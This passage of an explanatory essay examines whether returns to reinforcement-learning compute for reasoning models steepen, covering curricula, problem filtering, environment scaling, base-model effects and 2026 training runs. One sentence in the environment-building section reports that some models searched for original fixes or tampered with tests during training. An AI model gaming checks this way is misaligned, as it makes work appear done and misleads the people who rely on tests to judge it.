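The two subtracted terms are the chances that all 16 rollouts succeed and that all 16 fail.

| Pass rate | Groups with mixed results | Rollouts generated per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | 16 |
| 10% or 90% | 81% | 20 |
| 1% or 99% | 15% | 108 |
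| 0.1% or 99.9% | 1.6% | about 1,000 |

At a pass rate of 1%, getting a useful group takes nearly seven times as many rollouts as at 50%, and the group usually contains only one success, which weakens the update. Problems the model almost always solves waste as many rollouts as problems it almost never solves.

Wasting the same share of compute throughout training shifts the curve without changing its slope. But as a model trains on a fixed set of problems, it masters more of them, and the share of useful groups can fall. If that share falls tenfold for every hundredfold increase in compute, the number of useful groups grows only with the square root of compute, which halves the slope, just as steadily lengthening rollouts would. A curriculum that kept the share constant would restore the slope.

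In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested such a curriculum. They built environments that generate unlimited problems at adjustable difficulty, such as sorting a list of numbers, with longer lists at higher levels. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a narrow range of easy levels, the share of useful groups eventually fell to zero and learning stopped. With a fixed range that extended to very hard levels, learning continued, but most groups were useless.

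Their adaptive version starts at the easiest level. Whenever the model solves at least 90% of problems at the current top level, the environment adds a harder level, and it gradually drops the easiest ones. This approach kept a larger share of groups useful than any fixed range did, and it performed as well as or better than a fixed range set to the test's difficulty. When Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 256 environments at once, the level reached after 400 steps ranged from 0 to 12 depending on the environment. Nobody could have set all those levels by hand in advance, and a fixed range that covered all of them consistently did worse.

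These experiments make it plausible that a better curriculum can steepen the curve, because they show a kind of waste that grows during training and a way to prevent it. They don't measure how much compute the curriculum saves at different scores, so they don't show how much steeper the curve becomes. OpenAI may already have used such a curriculum for o1.

### Filtering problems by pass rate

A simpler method is to drop problems once the model has mastered them. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* permanently removed any problem on which the model's pass rate had reached 90%. Adding only this rule to the baseline raised the fitted ceiling, yet the paper's summary lists the curriculum among details that mainly affect efficiency and barely move the ceiling.

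The runs in the single-change test lasted only about 4,000 GPU-hours, and one pass through the training problems took about 1,500, so the filter could act only during the second and third passes. When a curve is fitted to such a short run, slower learning can easily look like a lower ceiling. Most such differences in the ceiling disappeared in the later tests of the finished ScaleRL recipe, but none of the seven versions listed there left out this filter. The evidence therefore shows that the filter helps, but not whether it raises the ceiling or only gets the model there sooner.

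Filtering cannot add new problems, so a long run repeats the ones it has. The 100,000-hour run had 7,400 steps, each with 2,048 rollouts (16 for each of 128 problems). It therefore went through the 52,000 training problems about 18 times, and more often through those that remained after filtering. The run may have levelled off near 65% partly because of this limited problem set, and new kinds of problem might have raised that level.

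Microsoft AI's June 2026 technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, describes a stricter filter. The model first generates 16 rollouts for each problem. If between 5% and 80% of them succeed (1 to 12 rollouts), the model continues to 128. Otherwise, the system discards the problem. It then trains on the full group of 128 only if between 10% and 80% of those rollouts succeed.

The early check saves a lot of computation. A problem with a true pass rate of 1% has about a 15% chance of getting through it, so it uses about 33 rollouts on average instead of 128. A problem with a 90% pass rate uses about 24. The range also favours hard problems, since it includes a 15% pass rate but not an 85% one. Microsoft AI does not report a run without the filter, so the filter's benefit for this model is unknown.

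A filter like this needs a large supply of problems. Microsoft AI collected 160,000 programming problems and more than 5 million science and maths problems, including a hardest subset of more than 550,000. Before training, it graded the difficulty of the science and maths problems by having four models of different strengths attempt them. If even the strongest model usually failed a problem, a judge compared the official answer with that model's most common answer, and Microsoft AI dropped the problem if the official answer looked wrong. Without this check, a filter for hard problems would also tend to select problems with wrong official answers.

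### Raising the length limit in stages

Microsoft AI also raised the maximum rollout length during training, doubling it four times from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000. A weak model early in training rarely benefits from very long reasoning, so a short limit saves compute. Until the last stage, the reward also included a small length penalty proportional to the problem's pass rate, which left the model freer to reason at length on hard problems.

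Raising the limit on rollout length in stages should combine the compute-efficient early progress of short rollouts with the higher performance ceiling of long ones in the ScaleRL experiments. Microsoft AI says the schedule significantly reduced the cost of the early stage but gives no figure.

Saving compute this way early in training can make the slope look worse. Suppose a model trained with long rollouts throughout needs 100 units of compute to reach 20% and 1,000 to reach 50%. If short rollouts reduce the first stage to 20 units and the rest of the training still takes 900, the model reaches 50% after 920 units. Every score now takes less compute, but going from 20% to 50% takes 46 times as much compute instead of 10 times, and the slope falls from 30 points per tenfold increase to 18. If OpenAI lengthened o1's rollouts in stages, this would have flattened its curve too.

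### Should training start with easy problems?

Many curricula go from easy to hard. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* that the developers of Kimi, a Chinese family of models, set up these stages by hand and also made problems with low success rates more likely to be selected. But RL tends to make a model's answers more alike as training continues, so a model that spends its early training on problems it can already solve may have less variety left for the hard ones.

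Sancaktar and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 3,036 coding problems of one difficulty level at a time. Easy problems gave the fastest early gains. Medium problems gave slightly slower gains but equal or better overall scores, and better results on medium and hard test problems. The model learned much more slowly from hard problems because it rarely earned a reward.

They then compared several orders of problem difficulty. Training from easy to hard problems worked quickly but did worse on harder test problems. Going from medium to easier problems gave a better balance, although progress on medium and hard test problems stalled once training moved to the easier problems. Starting with the hardest problems made the outcome depend heavily on chance, since a few lucky early successes could determine what the model learned. The researchers were not sure that any of these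 schedules beat training on medium problems alone.

They also trained the model on sequences of problems that built up to each hard one. A stronger model wrote easier versions of 1,012 hard problems. For example, a task about the directions of roads on a map began with finding the angle between two compass bearings. Practising on these sequences helped the model solve the medium and hard training problems, but the benefit on separate benchmarks was small and inconsistent. Most of the gain from a curriculum therefore seems to come from avoiding problems that are much too easy or too hard, rather than from the exact order.

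### More problems or more kinds of problem?

Developers can also expand the supply of tasks. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that "environment scaling" can mean collecting more rollouts on the same benchmark, adding tasks that follow the same rules, or building new worlds with different rules. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the option of varying the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and runs its actions.

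Sancaktar and colleagues found that adding more problems of the same kind helped little. Their model's performance levelled off early whether it trained on 25,000 real coding problems or 81,000. Adding 20,000 artificial problems to the smaller set worked better than using the larger set on most coding measures, even though the training budget stayed the same and the model therefore trained on each problem fewer times than with the smaller set alone.

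They also compared training on 20,000 problems from one environment with training on 5,000 from each of four. In the first environment, the model had to write a program. In the other three, it had to predict a program's output, work out which input had produced a given output, or find an input that made a program fail. The model trained on all four scored significantly better on maths tests, which neither version had trained on. On coding tests, it did slightly worse with one attempt per problem and better with ten.

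Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern over a wider range. They trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments with the same training setup and tested them on 50 unseen environments. Every larger set gave better results. The models trained on one environment lacked variety rather than problems, since a single environment can generate unlimited problems.

ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small reasoning model, had already trained for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems and had stopped improving. Zeng and colleagues trained it further on 400 new environments and compared it with a version that had continued on the original problems. The table shows the average gain on six benchmarks of maths, coding and logic.

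| Further training | GPU-hours | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 3,600 | 0.49 points |
| 400 new environments | 1,100 | 3.37 points |

The new environments added seven times as many points with less than a third of the compute. A different team produced the version that stayed on the original problems, so the tasks may not be the only difference. Still, this is good evidence that new tasks can raise a performance ceiling that more compute on the old tasks could not.

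These numbers are a poor basis for estimating a slope. The extra 1,100 hours increased the model's total RL compute by about 5%, and at that rate a tenfold increase would add well over 100 points. New tasks start a new S-curve, and the easiest gains come first. The o1 line also shows no sign of levelling off, so raising a ceiling would have helped o1 less than it helped ProRL.

A more controlled comparison started from a model with no previous RL for reasoning. With the same setup and number of steps, training on the 400 environments gave scores about 2 points higher on average than training on 103,000 maths problems. On AIME the two were about equal, and the best score with the new environments was roughly 1 point higher. That gain is impressive for environments not designed around competition maths, but far too small to double the slope of an AIME curve.

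Studies of agents (models that use tools over many steps) report larger gains. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tool-use benchmarks rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978. The score on one benchmark, which tests web search, rose from 7% to 47% and accounts for about half of the average gain. Scores rose more slowly beyond 500 environments.

*EnvFactory* (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 model with the same procedure on 50, 75 and 85 environments, and found steady improvement in all three. The paper describes diminishing returns because the gain was smaller from 75 to 85 environments than from 50 to 75, but the second step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first.

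Neither study measures how much scores improve with more RL compute. Both plot scores against the number of environments, and if a larger pool also meant more training, some of the gain came from the extra compute. EnvFactory's training also began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples, so its gains do not come from RL alone. In *EnvScaler* (2026), RL improved the models after supervised fine-tuning, but the curve for the number of environments covers only the fine-tuning, so it does not show how much more environments add to RL.

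### Would better environments beat the trend?

Epoch AI believes the slope has improved since o1, largely because tasks have become better and more varied. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees that environments matter a lot but doubts better ones will cause a sudden jump in progress. He was responding to the claim that companies had scaled up RL with poor environments and that progress would jump once they acquired good ones.

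Greenblatt thinks better environments already drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so the existing trend includes their contribution. He argues that steady progress comes from many separate advances, most of which look like breakthroughs to the people working on them, and that it would slow without new ones. He also argues that if companies only recently turned to environments, they moved effort away from other work that was probably almost as useful. He accepts that environments could be a far better investment than the alternatives, but he saw little public evidence for it.

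He also considers whether companies have been wasting compute through badly run training. He estimates that fixing these mistakes would be worth only about half a year of progress, even if it made compute four times as effective. New mistakes would also appear as companies moved to larger runs.

His spending estimates suggest that environments still had a lot of room to improve. An AI company could plausibly spend a billion dollars on them, enough for a million environments at $1,000 each. He guesses that training on one hard software task costs between $10 and $1,000 in compute, assuming 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each, and thinks spending a similar amount to build the task is reasonable. One reply to the post put a long rollout at about $7.50, which would justify spending several times more. Kourabi and Patel also report that labs buy simulated websites once and reuse them for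 later models.

Other replies questioned the trend itself, which Greenblatt takes from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete. Critics said these measurements were noisy, covered only about two years at the recent pace, and missed much of what people use AI for. Another objection was that an advance is "priced in" only if companies can move freely to the best investment, whereas AI companies are short of skilled people and of capacity to test ideas. They could then take a year or two to learn to use a new method well, and a late improvement in environments could still push progress above the trend.

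One commenter on the Redwood Research blog suggested that models might soon build environments for themselves, so that each generation would help train the next. Greenblatt expected this to happen gradually, with models first helping people build mediocre environments. Evidence since then mostly fits Greenblatt's expectation. In 2025, Zeng and colleagues tried using leading models to write environments, but found it hard to keep the problems clear and the checkers reliable, so they built all 400 environments by hand.

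By June 2026, Microsoft AI had automated much of the work of building environments. It started with 4.87 million proposed changes to public software projects, each linked to a reported issue. An AI agent turned 2.08 million of them into working test environments, and 265,617 passed all the later checks. The company also generated more than 150 tool-use environments, with about 130,000 tasks, from plain-English descriptions. People still had to design the pipeline and look for loopholes. Some models had searched the internet or the project's history for the original fix, or tampered with the tests. Such loopholes can teach a model to cheat even when an environment's pass rate is ideal.

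Greenblatt's trend measures ability over time, not ability per unit of compute, so his argument contradicts Epoch AI's less directly than it may seem. Suppose RL gains 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, and compute grows tenfold each year. Better environments then double that gain to 30 points, while growth in compute slows to about threefold a year. The model still gains about 15 points a year, so the trend looks unchanged even though the returns to compute have doubled.

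Greenblatt describes progress in making environments as a multiplier on training compute, which would shift the curve, while Epoch AI expects a steeper slope. Adaptive difficulty could steepen the slope by preventing waste that grows during a run. But nobody in this debate has published a matched test that measures the compute saved at several scores.

### Gains that an AIME curve cannot show

As Epoch AI pointed out, an AIME curve doesn't measure progress on other kinds of task. When Microsoft AI trained one model on both science problems and agent tasks, the science problems improved its software and tool-use skills, but the agent tasks didn't affect its science results. A company could therefore make its models much better at software engineering without changing their AIME scores.

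Adding non-maths tasks to a model's RL training could make its AIME curve look worse. If half of the RL compute goes to tasks that teach nothing about maths, maths training gets only half the compute shown on the chart's axis. At o1's slope, that lowers the score by about 5 points at every budget, even though the model has gained a new skill.

The penalty may be smaller in practice. The ScaleRL paper trained one model on maths and coding together and compared it with the paper's standard maths run.

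| Training tasks | Test | Ceiling | B | Cmid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Maths | 61.0% | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Maths and coding | Maths | 59.5% | 2.05 | 2,896 |
| Maths and coding | Coding | 61.5% | 1.09 | 1,675 |

Adding coding to the training mix hardly changed the maths curve. Its ceiling fell by less than the study's error margin, and reaching its midpoint took 14% more compute. The coding curve, from the same run with the same algorithm, was much more gradual. For coding, reaching 90% of the total gain took about 56 times as much compute as reaching 10%, compared with less than 9 times for maths. RL's returns depend so much on the task that the AIME line is a poor guide to what companies gain by training on software, even if Ord has read it correctly for maths.

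## Does the slope depend on the model that training starts from?

The o1 training curve depends on the base model OpenAI started from as well as on the recipe, which includes the algorithms, tasks and curricula. If better base models learn faster from RL, later curves could be steeper than o1's even if the recipe stayed the same. The early curves would then understate later returns, as Epoch AI believes, but the reason would be the weaker base model rather than an immature recipe.

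### Thirty-six runs with chess models

Testing this idea requires many base models that differ only in their pre-training, which would be far too expensive at the size of GPT-4o. In July 2026, Shen and colleagues used chess instead. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. They then fine-tuned the models on written-out lines of play, so that a model would go through several continuations before choosing a move, much as a reasoning model produces a chain of thought before its answer. Then they used GRPO to train the models on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution.

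The RL stage covered 36 combinations of model size and amount of pre-training, with four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters. Models with more pre-training improved faster. On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, the correlation between a run's slope and the logarithm of its pre-training tokens was 0.84, so differences in tokens account for about 70% of the variation in slope. In fits that also included model size, ten times as many tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to the slope, depending on which runs the researchers excluded. Ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points.

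Pre-training also determined how high the curve was. At the same high level of RL compute, models that had been better at predicting human moves almost always scored higher on the puzzles (a rank correlation of 0.99).

A higher ceiling may explain part of the steeper slope. Only the ten chess runs with the 20-million-parameter model were long enough to estimate ceilings, which ranged from 12% to 47% and rose with the quality of pre-training. On AIME, the ceiling has little room to rise, so a better base model could make the line much steeper only by raising the exponent B. We can't tell from the chess ceilings whether that happens.

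Part of the trend may also come from where each run was on its curve. A weak model in the slow early part of its S-curve has a shallow slope but may improve faster later. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that very early runs give unreliable slopes, and they describe the trend as local and say it may not hold outside the range they studied.

### How much compute should go to RL?

In the chess runs, the best way to divide a fixed budget between pre-training and RL depended on the budget's size. With a small budget, putting nearly all of it into pre-training gave the best scores, because extra RL could not make up for a weak base model. As the budget grew, RL's share of the best allocation rose from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. When Shen and colleagues used their fitted formula to choose the model size too, the share rose from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter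 model was best to 28% where a 680-million-parameter model was best. Quite different splits gave nearly the same score, but the best range still moved towards RL as the budget grew.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL run used only 3.75% as many GPU-hours as its pre-training, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. If language models behave like the chess models, early reasoning models got too little RL, and the rapid growth in RL that Ord describes was a sensible use of money. But the optimal RL share in the chess experiments is well below the roughly equal split between pre-training and RL that Ord saw in Grok 4.

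### From chess to mathematics

Shen and colleagues warn against using their numbers to make predictions about language models. The chess models have a vocabulary of 81 tokens, a program can check every move exactly, and the models need no knowledge of the world. Predictions were also less accurate for the largest chess models, which are still far smaller than companies' models. The typical error was 4.8 points when the researchers predicted the results of the 680-million-parameter models from the three smaller sizes, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 points when they predicted any other size from the remaining three.

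To test whether the pattern holds for text, they pre-trained a language model with about 1 billion parameters, mostly on mathematical writing. They saved 14 versions of it at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, and gave each the same fine-tuning and the same RL on about 25,000 maths problems. The slope again rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens.

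This result is more relevant to o1 because the model tested reasons in words about maths. But it comes from one pre-training run of a small model, and GPT-4 was trained on about 50 times as many tokens, by the estimate Ord uses. The trend could level off long before training reaches that many tokens.

### Larger models learn faster, up to a point

Model size had the weaker effect in the chess runs, but its range there was small. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied GRPO to seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using about 50,000 maths problems. They measured the error rate L, the share of test problems a model gets wrong, and found that it followed this rule:

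log L = −k × log C + E

C is RL compute, E is a constant for each model, and k measures how fast the model learns. For a model with N parameters, they fitted k as:

k = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

Under this formula, k rises with model size but never exceeds Kmax. In one fit to the base models, Kmax was 0.135 and N0, the size at which a model learns at half the maximum rate, was about 13 billion parameters. The next table uses that fit to estimate the effect of ten times as much RL compute, starting from each model's score at the end of training.

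| Parameters | Score after RL | Share of remaining errors removed by 10x compute | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 7% | 1% | 1 |
| 7 billion | 34% | 10% | 7 |
| 14 billion | 45% | 15% | 8 |
| 32 billion | 54% | 20% | 9 |
| 72 billion | 61% | 23% | 9 |

Going from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters nearly doubles the share of errors that extra compute removes. The benefit then levels off. The 72-billion-parameter model learns slightly faster than the 32-billion-parameter model but has fewer errors left to remove, so their slopes in points are about equal. With little compute, the 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than the larger one for the same amount, because a smaller model can take more training steps.

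A larger model also takes more compute to pre-train, so this is another benefit of pre-training, not of the RL recipe. All the runs used GRPO, and Tan and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm would change the pattern.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether part of the recipe, training repeatedly on too few problems, could have made early RL inefficient. They kept the total number of training examples fixed and repeated smaller sets more often. A 7-billion-parameter model did about as well when it saw each problem 25 times as when it saw each once, although it clearly overfitted at 100 repeats. Moderate reuse therefore probably did little to flatten o1's curve. But o3's RL compute was 10,000 times that of the earliest o1 point, so reuse could have been much heavier than in this test.

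*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* makes a similar comparison using its own recipe, ScaleRL. It applies ScaleRL to Llama 4 Scout, which has many more parameters than the 17 billion it uses for each token, and to the 8-billion-parameter model used in most of the paper's tests. Scout had a much higher ceiling and beat the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. The sixfold difference somewhat exaggerates Scout's advantage, because the smaller model's curve was nearly flat by the end of its run. The higher ceiling matters more, since more RL compute could not have taken the smaller model that far.

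### Does RL add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

If the base model matters this much, RL may only bring out abilities that the model gained in pre-training. On this view, the base model can already solve, in a small share of attempts, any problem that RL will teach it to solve, and RL makes those successes common. Pre-training would then limit what any RL recipe could achieve.

This view draws heavily on *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them in maths, programming and visual reasoning when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about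 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues also read the base models' reasoning on some of the hardest problems, and found at least one valid solution to nearly all of those the models had solved.

A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, in contrast, stayed well ahead of its base model however many attempts both had, so the apparent limit applied to RL but not to every kind of further training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a theoretical reason: ordinary RL learns only from the model's own attempts, so it can strengthen, preserve or lose the solutions they contain, but it needs an outside source to add others. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) points out that the same RL method can also produce different behaviour after different pre-training.

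Even if the base model sets a limit, the recipes in the 2025 study fell far short of it. Yue and colleagues took the base model's pass@256 as a rough upper bound and compared it with the one-attempt score after RL. The gap was about 43 points for all six algorithms they tried. That leaves a lot of room for a better recipe, and the researchers called for better exploration, longer training and tasks with many steps.

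Pass@256 also can't show whether a model lacks an ability or just uses it very rarely. If a model solves a problem in a fraction p of attempts, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 256 attempts, that chance is 92% for a problem with a 1% pass rate, 23% at 0.1%, and 2.5% at 0.01%. If RL raised the pass rate from 0.01% to 50%, the result would look like a new ability in this test, and for most practical purposes it would be one.

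### Problems gained and problems lost

Longer training may take a model further. ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), Liu and colleagues argue that prolonged RL let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed to solve despite extensive sampling. But long training on the same tasks doesn't help indefinitely. A later ProRL model had stopped improving until Zeng and colleagues trained it in new environments.

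RL can also teach a model to solve new problems while its overall pass@256 falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. The model learned to solve some problems that the original model had not solved in 256 attempts, but it increasingly lost the ability to solve others. Training only on the problems that were initially hardest raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The choice of training problems, which is part of the recipe, therefore affects how many abilities RL adds or removes.

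*KARL* (2026) reports a clearer gain for agents. After three rounds of RL, a model's best of two attempts was better than its base model's best of 16. This is limited evidence of a new ability, because the base models in the 2025 study often needed far more than 16 attempts to catch up.

The chess models show how gains and losses can occur together, because researchers can see the probability a model gives to every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder ones, it also raised some correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it strengthened some wrong moves too. Shen and colleagues found that sharpening the earlier preferences by the same amount everywhere would explain only a little over half of the variation in the final move probabilities. One-attempt scores rose throughout training, while pass@16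 stayed nearly flat in the larger models. For those models, more pre-training was often a better way to raise pass@16 than more RL.

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported gains and losses in language models too. They studied a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 12 billion, both trained on 48,000 maths problems. On most maths benchmarks, pass@1 rose but pass@1024 fell. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

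Whether training raised or lowered scores depended on both the base model and the training tasks. The same maths training changed pass@1024 on the 2025 AIME in opposite directions for Qwen and Gemma. For Qwen, adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

Cheng and colleagues also compared how the Qwen model solved 240 questions before and after RL. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base attempts compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 attempts after RL used a faster binary search. The base model may still have been able to use the faster method, because a strategy it uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 attempts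 44% of the time. The researchers also proved, in a simplified model, that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k, so a higher pass@1024 doesn't prove that RL created a new strategy.

### What this means for the slope

A limit set by the base model would lower the ceiling, and the o1 and o3 line shows no sign of having reached a ceiling. Such a limit can't explain why the line on AIME was shallow from the start. But the idea that RL makes rare successes common suggests how pre-training could affect the slope.

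Suppose a model learns a type of problem after solving a few examples of it. A type with a 1% pass rate takes about 100 attempts per success, and one with a 0.1% pass rate takes about 1,000. If the types' pass rates are spread evenly across orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in RL compute makes the same number of new types learnable, and the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. At o1's slope, about a sixth of the exam would fall within each order of magnitude of pass rate.

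In this simple picture, a base model that solves every type of problem ten times as often shifts the curve to the left. A base model that improves most on the hardest types narrows the spread of success rates, which makes the curve steeper. If the success rates on the same problems spanned half as many orders of magnitude, the slope would double with the same recipe. This calculation leaves out the skills that real models carry over from easy problems to hard ones.

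### Who gets the credit for a steeper curve?

In published experiments, the base model seems to affect the slope more than the algorithm does. Changing the loss in ScaleRL raised the exponent B by about 14%, while going from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters nearly doubled the share of errors that extra RL compute removed. These figures measure different things, but the second is large enough that a steeper curve can't be credited to a new recipe if the base model changed too. The effect of tasks is harder to compare because the studies of new environments didn't measure slopes.

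Gains can't always be divided cleanly between the base model and RL. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* also reports that removing the 32-bit final layer from ScaleRL made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but hurt Scout, so the same fix helped Scout more. In the chess formula, increasing both pre-training tokens and RL compute tenfold adds about 1.7 points more than the sum of the gains from increasing each alone.

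To separate the effect of the base model from that of the recipe, a company would have to train its old and new base models with each of the two recipes. OpenAI has published no such comparison. The problem may not arise when comparing o1 and o3, which reportedly share a base model, but it would for any later model with a new base.

The source of the improvement also affects how much compute it takes. A better recipe may take little extra compute to reuse once researchers have found it, while a better base model can require much more pre-training. In the chess runs, ten times as many pre-training tokens steepened the slope by under 2 points, which would be an inefficient way to improve RL if it were the only benefit. But companies also improve their base models for other reasons, and would then get the better RL returns without extra pre-training.

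Even if better base models have steeper RL curves, Ord's exchange rate between RL and inference might not change, because better pre-training may also steepen the inference line. Tan and colleagues found that larger models generally wrote longer answers as RL continued, and that accuracy rose too. They interpret this rise in accuracy as a sign that larger models also gain more from extra inference compute.

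## Do the long training runs of 2026 show steeper returns?

Most of the experiments described so far used small models or short runs. In 2026, Meta and Microsoft published RL curves for large models, which they trained after more than a year of public research into the faults of early recipes. If better recipes have made the curves much steeper, the improvement should appear in runs like these.

### Muse Spark

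Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from a rebuilt training programme, in April 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) charts the model's RL training. On the training tasks, pass@1 and pass@16 rose linearly with the logarithm of training steps. Accuracy on held-out tasks also rose smoothly, though Meta describes only the training curves as log-linear.

The pass@16 curve helps in judging whether the gains can last. If the algorithm compares 16 rollouts per task, as GRPO often does, pass@16 is the share of tasks on which it has at least one success to learn from. A steady rise means the model continued to solve more of the tasks it had been failing, so training did not run out of useful hard problems. Meta also takes the curve as a sign that RL preserved the variety of the model's reasoning. That is harder to establish from 16 attempts at training tasks, because the losses that Cheng and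 colleagues found on maths benchmarks appeared at 1,024 attempts on new problems.

The slope is hard to use because Meta measures RL compute in steps and doesn't say how much computation a step takes. That amount probably changed during the run. Meta's reward penalizes long thinking, and on AIME the model's answers grew longer, then became much shorter, then grew again. If the training rollouts did the same, each step took less compute for a while in the middle of the run. A line that is straight when plotted against steps would then bend when plotted against compute, and it would be steeper where the answers were short.

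### MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft's June 2026 model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft AI trained it without any reasoning written by other companies' models, so RL had to develop its chain of thought from nothing. Microsoft AI first trained three specialist models with RL: one for science, maths and contest programming, one for software engineering and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then trained a single model to imitate all three and finished with a short RL stage.

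*Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026) plots the first specialist's scores on AIME 2025 and on hard contest-programming problems, and the second specialist's scores on SWE-bench Verified. It describes the scores as rising log-linearly over many thousands of steps. The vertical axis of the AIME chart runs from 20% to 100%, so the plotted gain is at most 80 points. The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 73.5% on SWE-bench Verified, but these scores include the effects of merging the specialists and of the last RL stage, so they are not the end points of the curves.

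The largest RL job used 4,864 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, about 84% of them to generate rollouts and the rest to update the model. A day at that size uses about 117,000 chip-hours, more than the longest ScaleRL run used in total. Microsoft AI does not report the total RL compute, but its pre-training figures allow a rough comparison. Pre-training lost 51 hours to overhead, a tenth of the run, which implies about three weeks on roughly 8,000 chips, or 4 million chip-hours. The largest RL job would have had to run for about five weeks to use that many. Without knowing how long the RL jobs lasted, outsiders can't tell whether RL was a small part of this model's training compute or most of it.

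Like Meta, Microsoft AI plots its curves against training steps. One of its updates uses up to 12,000 rollouts, compared with 512 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so a step at Microsoft can involve much more training than a step at DeepSeek. Each step also took more compute as Microsoft raised the limit on rollout length sixteenfold during training. If the average length also rose sixteenfold while the number of steps rose a hundredfold, the slope against compute would be about 60% of the slope against steps.

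### A climb with several restarts

The maths and science curve joins several runs. From time to time, Microsoft AI collected successful solutions from the RL run, trained a base model to imitate them, and continued RL from there. It found about a million solutions were enough to match the earlier model's performance. Solutions from several late stages worked better than those from the final stage alone, perhaps because they were more varied and left the model more room to explore.

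These restarts had two main uses. Sometimes training had collapsed, which appears on the chart as a sudden drop, and going back to a slightly earlier version of the model often didn't help because that version was already damaged. At other times the company had a better base model and wanted to transfer the earlier progress to it. A better base could raise the curve or, as in Shen and colleagues' experiments, make it steeper, with no change to the RL recipe. The imitation stage also uses compute that a count of RL steps leaves out.

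The recipe also changed along the way. Some early collapses came from the kind of numerical mismatch that ScaleRL's 32-bit final layer reduces. Microsoft AI also automated the upper clipping limit, to which DAPO had been very sensitive. A controller raises the limit when the model's choices become too uniform and lowers it when they become too varied. Another cap prevents rare, extreme probability ratios from causing huge updates. Collapses became less frequent as the company made such changes.

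This is good evidence that a mature recipe can make productive use of a much longer run, but it doesn't give the slope against compute. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the AIME score rose by 70 points over a hundredfold increase in steps. That would be 35 points per tenfold increase, about twice o1's slope. If rollouts also became 16 times as long, the slope against compute would be about 22. If newer base models supplied 10 of the 70 points, RL's share of that slope would be about 19, not far above o1's 16.5. Other corrections would raise the slope, because collapsed runs waste steps and starting with short rollouts can make a curve look shallower than it otherwise would.

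### Two sets of tasks, one base model

Cheng and colleagues' October 2026 study was much smaller, but it allows a cleaner comparison. They trained their Qwen model twice with the same algorithm, once on the maths problems alone and once with the 5,000 coding problems added. They fitted straight lines to the scores from the first 200 steps, measuring compute in GPU-hours. The table shows the slopes, converted to points per tenfold increase in compute.

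| Test | Trained on maths | Trained on maths and coding |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 21.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.8 | 10.9 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.5 | 12.9 |

The run that mixed coding problems with maths had a steeper curve than the maths run on all five tests, and its slope on AIME 2024 was about two-thirds steeper. According to the fitted lines, both runs needed about 300 GPU-hours to reach 20% on that exam, but the maths run needed about 1,900 to reach 30%, while the mixed run needed about 830. Both runs used the same base model and algorithm, and their compute was measured in the same unit.

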